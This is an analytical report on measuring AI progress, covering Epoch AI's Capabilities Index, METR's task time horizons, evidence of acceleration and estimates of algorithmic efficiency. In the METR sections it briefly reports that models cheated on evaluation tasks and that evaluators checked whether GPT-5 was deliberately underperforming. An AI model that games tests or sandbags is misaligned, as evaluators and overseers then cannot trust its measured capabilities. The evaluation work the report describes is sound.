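### Forecasts and a simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues used a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1.81 units and GPT-5 had 2.65. The gap of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 24 points. They found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or roughly 13 ECI points. Extending that trend to October 2028 gave 4.4 units, or about 192 on the ECI scale.

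They called this forecast naive and showed that the same kind of line, drawn at the start of September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because the first reasoning models arrived that month. The paper also uses the scores for other purposes, such as estimating how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development, and if this line suddenly steepened, that could be an early sign. Ho and colleagues tested how soon they could detect such an acceleration using the index. They simulated models and benchmarks, doubled the models' rate of improvement from a chosen date, and fitted a line with one bend to the results. They counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

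With moderate noise in the scores and every model speeding up, the method detected the change in two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half to four times the standard level. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the artificial data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period observed. If an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that progress had just doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 23%, even if the method never missed a real case. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide when to investigate further.

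The simulation was probably too favourable in assuming that new benchmarks would keep getting harder at a steady rate. In a real acceleration, models could improve faster than people produced harder benchmarks, and the scores would then become less precise when analysts most needed them.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI bases its rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models on 13 models that set a record when they were released, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024. Its rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning comes from ten record-setting models. Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower rate covers only March 2023 to February 2025. The two rates therefore largely compare an earlier period with a later one.

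The faster line has held up well so far. Epoch AI fitted it to data from 1 September 2026, in which the latest record dated from June. The line gives a score of 165.3 for 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

The slower line is much less secure because it starts with GPT-4, whose score was very high for its date. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the next record-holder, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5. Leaving out GPT-4 and fitting a line to the other nine models gives 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval of 120.8 to 130.1, and a version OpenAI released three months later scored four points lower.

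| Analysis | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, converted to ECI points | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95× |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | about 8 | about 15 | 1.9× |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2× |
| The same data without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 1.3× |

Starting just after a quiet year is also a selective choice, so 1.3× is better treated as a low estimate than as a correction. The second row comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis that extended the index back to 2021, though Epoch AI warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A factor of slightly under two seems the most reasonable estimate.

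The first two analyses put the change in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. Reasoning could still be the cause, because the early date may just reflect the shape of the fitted line. If scores jump in September, a line that can bend but not jump has to bend earlier to fit them.

Scores do seem to have jumped with the arrival of reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day. The version for ordinary use scored 139.0, and the one trained to reason at length scored 144.8. Part of this gain comes from using more computation for each answer, and the ECI does not adjust for speed or price.

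The steeper line may show faster progress, or it may reflect a change in what the index measures. A model's score depends mostly on benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for that model, and these change as models improve. In 2023 many of them tested general knowledge and common sense, whereas several of the hardest ones now test mathematics and programming. If models had always improved at a constant rate in each subject, but faster in mathematics than in general knowledge, the index would mainly follow knowledge at first and mathematics later. It would then bend upward even though progress had not sped up in either subject.

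Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a way to check this, because it tested narrower measures alongside the ECI. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to only the earlier data and scored its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

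Three of the four measures had accelerated: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index built only from mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fit each of the three best, with the line for reasoning models rising about two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the analysts couldn't settle on a precise rate. Because the mathematics index also accelerated, the acceleration in the ECI isn't just a result of tests shifting from knowledge to mathematics.

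However, the three measures overlap, which makes their agreement less impressive. Most of the mathematics benchmarks also feed into the ECI, and METR's tasks largely involve software. Computers can check answers in both mathematics and software, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on both.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The evidence for faster progress is good in mathematics and programming but weak for skills that are harder to grade, so the ECI's rate of 14 points a year may not apply to those skills.

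### More than one kind of ability

Models with the same ECI often get different scores on the same benchmark, although the formula gives each model a single capability and so predicts equal scores. In an earlier version of the index, three models had ECIs of almost exactly 138.6, but on OTIS Mock AIME, Claude Opus 4.1 (with extended reasoning switched off) scored 40%, OpenAI's o3-mini 64% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 73%.

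Some of these differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. They also cite an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, who used a statistical method to find the main ways models' scores vary together. Most of the variation came from two components. The first was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's models often do.

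Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics and software. To calculate them, analysts keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. *AI in math* reports these results for the two leading models of mid-September 2026:

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
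| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra leads by two points overall but trails by three in software, so the general score would mislead a company choosing a programming assistant. Such gaps can change from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores, a smaller gap than in earlier models.

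These separate scores can't show whether mathematics has progressed faster than software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't help explain the acceleration.

The single scale fits even less well when people are included. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of difficulty can fit both groups.

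In 2026 a group of outside analysts rebuilt the index with four kinds of ability instead of one, and added nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence"), scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks ("agentic capabilities"), and older question-and-answer tests. By late August 2026, the best models scored above all nine human levels in scientific knowledge. They roughly matched a skilled generalist on practical tasks, and scored above the average person but below experts on puzzles.

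The four-part version predicted scores it hadn't seen much better than a single index did. But the average participant had only about six scores, which is very few for estimating four abilities. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation found different sets of abilities. The analysts had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on puzzles. The results are good evidence that one dimension is not enough, but much weaker evidence about when AI will overtake a particular group of people.

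### Why keep a single number

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which aims to measure a general ability that helps with many tasks. Some evidence supports the comparison. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation in results. ECI scores also predicted METR's time horizons better than most individual benchmarks did, although the index's data didn't include those time horizons.

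With so few scores per model, one number is also about as much as the data can support without strong extra assumptions. A single scale lets analysts answer questions without choosing a favourite benchmark. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the two averages don't match well. New models arrive at irregular intervals, and the result depends on when one measures the gap. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more heavily for benchmarks, in which case the true gap would be larger.

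Combining benchmarks cannot add information that the benchmarks lack. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, so the score depends partly on how test makers package their questions. A highly specialised model may also get a low ECI despite being excellent at its own job. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then had the two highest ECI scores. The ECI is useful for following the pace of progress on benchmark-like tasks, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can do someone's job.

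### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has adapted the index for internal use, according to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a safety report published with the model. Its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Relatively few benchmarks link the private data to the public data, so the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's.

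Anthropic fitted two lines to the scores of its best models over time and compared the slopes to see whether AI had begun to speed up its own research. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three recent models Anthropic used as the turning point. The range is wide because few models fall after each turning point. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

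Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI models had not helped them significantly. Technical staff did report that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also requires computing power for experiments, and Anthropic estimated that this level of help would less than double the overall pace of progress. It acknowledged that the interviews were its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

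Outsiders can't reproduce these results because they don't have the private benchmarks. Epoch AI's September trend data also doesn't include Mythos Preview. The highest public scores rose by about 15 points a year from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, close to the rate since 2024, with no sign of a second acceleration. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't find a clear explanation for the difference between the two indexes. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and long practical tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because programming and long practical tasks matter more for automating AI research.

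METR has since used Anthropic's version in an independent assessment of the company, published in November 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than Anthropic's latest published figure, mainly because METR could include newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

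## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it can finish

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person takes to do the same work, which is a more familiar unit than ECI points. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much sooner, so the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can keep working.

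### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. People took 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program to do it. The hardest tasks include making a trading simulator run 30 times faster, which is an eight-hour job.

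METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience as they attempted the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. For example, if two people finish a task in 40 and 90 minutes, its length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time instead.

A model attempts the same tasks through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. It tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff also look for attempts in which the model cheated. They then fit a curve for each model:

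probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses, but METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time rather than on the models' scores.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. METR first put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which gives the slope:

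β = ln 4 ÷ ln(137 ÷ 25) = 1.386 ÷ 1.701 = 0.815

For an eight-hour task, 0.815 × ln(137 ÷ 480) is −1.02, and σ(−1.02) is 26%, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed in about a quarter of its attempts.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

On METR's curve, the 50% horizon is 4^(1 ÷ β) times the 80% horizon. That factor is 4 when β is 1, and 5.5 for GPT-5, whose curve is flatter. Kwa and colleagues found factors between 4 and 6 for the models they tested.

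The curves are this flat because the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The overall success rate reaches 80% only when tasks are so short that few of them include anything the model can't do.

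The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a different explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a long task is a chain of steps and that a mistake at any step ends the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, success declines in the same way as a radioactive substance decays:

probability of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life. A model would succeed at 25% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 12.5% of tasks three times as long. The formula gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.32h, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of h.

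Ord's formula has one free number per model, which makes it easy to test, and its predictions don't match the measurements. It implies that 80% horizons are about 3 times shorter than 50% horizons, but the measured factor is 4 to 6. For GPT-5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured one is 25 minutes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now accepts that the risk of failure probably falls during a task. Models therefore do worse than his formula predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon, and better on longer ones.

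A standard way to model a risk of failure that falls during a task is to add a second number, K, so that the probability of success is 2^(−(t ÷ h)^K). The risk falls when K is below 1. Setting K to 0.67 makes the curve pass through both of GPT-5's published horizons.

| Length of task for a person | METR's curve | Ord's constant risk | Falling risk (K = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% | 89% |
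| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% | 20% |

These are predictions from three formulas, not measured results. METR's curve and the falling-risk curve are almost the same up to the 50% horizon, so we can't tell which is right from tasks shorter than that.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, treats an attempt as a contest between the model and the task rather than as a chain of steps. The contest is much like a chess match between two rated players. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h ÷ (h + t), which is METR's curve with β set to 1.

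GPT-5's all-or-nothing results also suggest that its failures are not fully explained by a constant risk. If every two-hour task were close to a coin toss, GPT-5 would get the same result in all six attempts on fewer than one in ten of them, but it did so on about two-thirds. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on the particular task. That could itself make the risk appear to fall as an attempt goes on, because the attempts that last longest without failing are mostly at tasks that suit the model.

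A model's 99% horizon matters to anyone who wants to hand it work without checking the results. For GPT-5, this horizon is 29 seconds on METR's curve, two minutes on Ord's and 14 seconds on the falling-risk curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

### From seven months to 3.6

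Kwa and colleagues plotted each frontier model's horizon against its release date and found that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval: 166 to 240 days). The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the longest horizon when METR first published the result in March 2025. The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

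METR has revised its tasks twice since then.

| Date | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 7 months since 2019 | about 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| January 2026 | 228 | 4.3 months since 2023, 2.9 months since 2024 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | as in January | | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | new, harder tasks | about 3.6 months | up to 27 hours |

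METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much changing the tasks alone can affect the measured trend. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks but doubled every 131 days on the new ones, although the models were mostly the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for choosing them.

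The latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Readers who compare their 27 hours with the one hour of March 2025 will get a slower rate than the one they report. Going from 1 to 27 takes log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings, and the two dates are 20 months apart:

20 months ÷ 4.75 = 4.2 months per doubling

Doubling every 4.2 months means growth of about 7× a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means 10×. Over 20 months, the faster rate would have turned one hour into 47 hours.

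Much of the difference could come from the starting point. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. The doubling time is 3.5 months if we start from 32 minutes and 5.1 months if we start from 106. The end date is also uncertain. If the best model came out two months before METR's report, the doubling time is 3.8 months instead of 4.2. A line fitted to many models also needn't pass through either of these two.

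The change of tasks is a bigger problem, because the one-hour and 27-hour estimates come from different tests. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 34 minutes on the new tasks, the two-point calculation would give 3.6 months. A drop of that size is plausible, given what happened to GPT-4's estimate in January. The fitted rate is the better guide, and the 4.2 months is mainly useful as a sign that it is roughly right.

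Both figures imply much faster growth than the original seven-month doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the January revision, also put growth at about 10× a year. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November rate does not show a slowdown yet.

### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

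METR publishes its results and analysis code, so outsiders can redo the statistics. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analyst writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) asked what happens if the human completion times are wrong. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when it is based on one or two people's times or on a guess.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. The horizons themselves are much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress.

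An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have introduced one by giving its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons are growing faster than METR reports. METR's public data isn't enough to settle this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the missing details.

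METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 26 models' results on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

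An observation by Kwa and colleagues may help explain this. In recordings of 5- to 15-minute tasks, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Differences in length between such tasks may have little to do with how hard the work is.

The flat stretch probably exaggerates progress between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and the first models to pass half an hour. It can't explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours, because the relationship is close to a straight line on that part of the scale. Estimates of the recent pace are therefore more reliable than those for 2023 and 2024, at least in this respect.

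### Too few long tasks

Long tasks are expensive to make and to time. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest.

The effect was obvious a month later, when Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and puts more weight on a simpler count: of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. With so few tasks left unsolved, the suite could barely measure differences between strong models.

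METR accepts the objection. In May 2026 it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added longer tasks. These should help for a while, but if the length of tasks that the best models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours now to 270 hours in a year.

Cotra also doubts that "time horizon" means much for very long tasks. An hour of debugging a single failure is hard to split between people, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do at once. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, but most large software projects fall between that case and a single indivisible task. If a model could divide such projects well, its horizon might jump from weeks to years without much change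 in its underlying ability. Cotra expects dividing them to be difficult, so this probably wouldn't work completely.

### Which people, and how good

METR's contractors are skilled but new to the code they work on. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs from METR's own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintain it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81.

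Readers who take a two-hour horizon to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work would therefore overestimate what a model can do. METR replies that they should picture a new hire or a freelancer. The small experiment supports this, since the models' success rates on the repairs were consistent with the contractors' times and much lower than the maintainers' times would suggest.

Another objection is that METR overstates human performance. It leaves out failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, and on the longest tasks people often failed more than half the time. Measured the same way as a model, METR's contractors would have a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with people's actual success rates instead of a fixed 50% success rate. METR replies that its payment scheme encouraged people to give up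 early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more, so their failures are weak evidence of their ability.

METR is right that 1.5 hours is too low for a person who is trying to finish. But some of the failures were surely genuine, and ignoring them makes the tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Ignoring failures therefore understates the horizons, but the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code overstates them, probably by more.

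### Passing the test and doing the job

Automatic scoring can check whether code gives the right output, but not whether a colleague would accept the work. In follow-up research, METR judged AI work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, and says performance dropped substantially.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or the risk of an irreversible mistake. The average task had 3.2 kinds and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional kind lowered success by about 8 percentage points, after controlling for task length.

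METR's main reply is that models improved about as fast on its messier tasks as on its cleaner ones. On tasks under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. That is good evidence for the trend within the range of messiness METR tested, but it can't show what happens on something as messy as a research paper, because none of its tasks were nearly that messy.

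The November revision partly fills this gap with open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers.

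*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, Naam puts the frontier benchmark horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

The ratio of 133 is too high to use as a criticism of METR, because Naam calculated the 26.7 hours from ECI scores and METR never measured it. METR's own figure of 27 hours is a 50% horizon. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the best model's 80% horizon would be between 4.5 and 7 hours, or roughly 22 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam gets a similar ratio, 33, when comparing the same models.

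Part of that gap may come from whose working time is being measured. If OpenAI's figure refers to the time its own staff would need, METR's factor of 5 to 18 between maintainers and contractors could explain most of the gap. That factor is based on just a handful of repairs, so this is only a possible explanation.

Naam's other finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. A constant gap between tests and real work would leave the doubling time unchanged, but a widening gap means that METR's trend overstates progress on real work. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle the question, but more data of this kind could, and it would be more useful than another set of clean tasks.

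Some of the criticism concerns how people use the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects that reading, saying on its website that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and a program can't score success in them. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

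### What METR can measure without a lab's help

METR needs little from a developer to test a released model. Kwa and colleagues ran the models through interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to any customer, and METR recruited and timed the human participants itself. Outsiders can re-analyse the published results without access to the models, but they can't repeat the tests, because METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train on them.

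Even public access to models depends on the companies. In January 2026 METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It had never been able to test the original GPT-3, and used a substitute that OpenAI described as equivalent.

Evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. They also need it to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, because the model's answers alone may not reveal this. For GPT-5, METR used another AI to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about the model. METR reports in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and that it also uncovered many cases of cheating.

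The companies' help can come with limits on what METR may publish. Time horizons can't show how much AI is speeding up research inside a company, so METR examined this directly at Anthropic. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of this assessment on trust, whereas they can recalculate a time horizon from METR's data.

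## Separating better methods from more compute

Benchmark scores and time horizons show how quickly models improve but not why. Frontier developers have increased their training compute about fivefold each year while also finding better network designs, training techniques and data. Better methods don't depend on the supply of chips and power in the same way compute does, so a forecast of AI progress after compute growth slows depends on how much each has contributed so far.

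The split also affects whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates AI systems doing AI research with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. Progress became self-sustaining and kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

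### Effective compute

Analysts measure better methods by the compute they save. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3×. Effective compute combines this gain with the physical quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later it trains another with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that are three times as efficient. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has grown 5 × 3 = 15-fold. If a lack of new chips had kept the second training run at 10²⁵ FLOP, effective compute would have grown only threefold.

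On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for log 5 ÷ log 15 = 59% of the growth in this example, and methods for 41%. If methods had improved tenfold instead of threefold, the shares would be reversed. Both rates of improvement in methods are within the range of published estimates, so analysts can't yet say with confidence whether compute or methods contribute more.

### A scaling law that improves over time

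Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. They then allowed each parameter and each token to become more useful every year. In simplified form:

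loss = A ÷ (N × e^(a × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × t))^β

- N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date.
- a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods make parameters and data more effective.
- α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the dataset grow.
- A and B are constants that depend on the text used for testing.

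Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. If better methods make a model perform as though N were growing at a continuous rate of a per year and D at a rate of b, they raise effective compute at a rate of a + b, doubling it every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, after comparing about 90 versions of it by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× down to 1.8× a year.

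That interval assumes that the chosen equation is right. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, and the fast end of that range is an implausible 256× a year. Anson Ho, the lead author, used updated data to give an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter. The central estimate is still about 3×.

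The 2024 paper also extended its trend from 2014 to 2023, which gave a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that they hadn't observed a gain that large in their data.

### When compute and methods rise together

The main difficulty is that developers adopted better methods and bought more chips at the same time. Suppose the best models gain 13 ECI points a year while their training compute grows fivefold. All of these explanations fit equally well:

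| Gain from ten times more compute, with the same methods | Efficiency gain from better methods |
|---|---|
| 18.6 points | none |
| 11.1 points | 3× a year |
| 7.7 points | 10× a year |

Some developers train much larger models than others in the same year, and a regression can use those differences to estimate the effect of compute. If every developer scaled up at the same pace, no amount of this data would separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

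However, the differences aren't random. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to scale and underestimates progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the regression estimated 16.5% when dataset size and method quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

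There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. The benefit of more data, β, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression. Underestimating the benefit of data means overestimating the contribution of better methods, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. Taken literally, this would lengthen the halving time from about eight months to more than six years. Whitfill cautions that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

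### An estimate from families of models

The 2025 paper behind the ECI partly avoids this problem by using models that a single developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes. Within such a family, differences in capability should come from compute alone. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and fitted:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

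Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. The paper used the average k from the Llama families, 0.168, to calculate b for other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6×.

The result depends heavily on which model family is used. Ten times more compute added about 11 points on the ECI scale for Llama 2 but only about 7 for Llama 3.1. The estimated efficiency gain is 4× a year using Llama 2 alone and 20× using Llama 3.1 alone. Including statistical error, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different. The approach deals with the correlation between compute and methods, but it relies on 12 models from one company to represent the whole industry.

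### Reaching old levels and advancing the frontier

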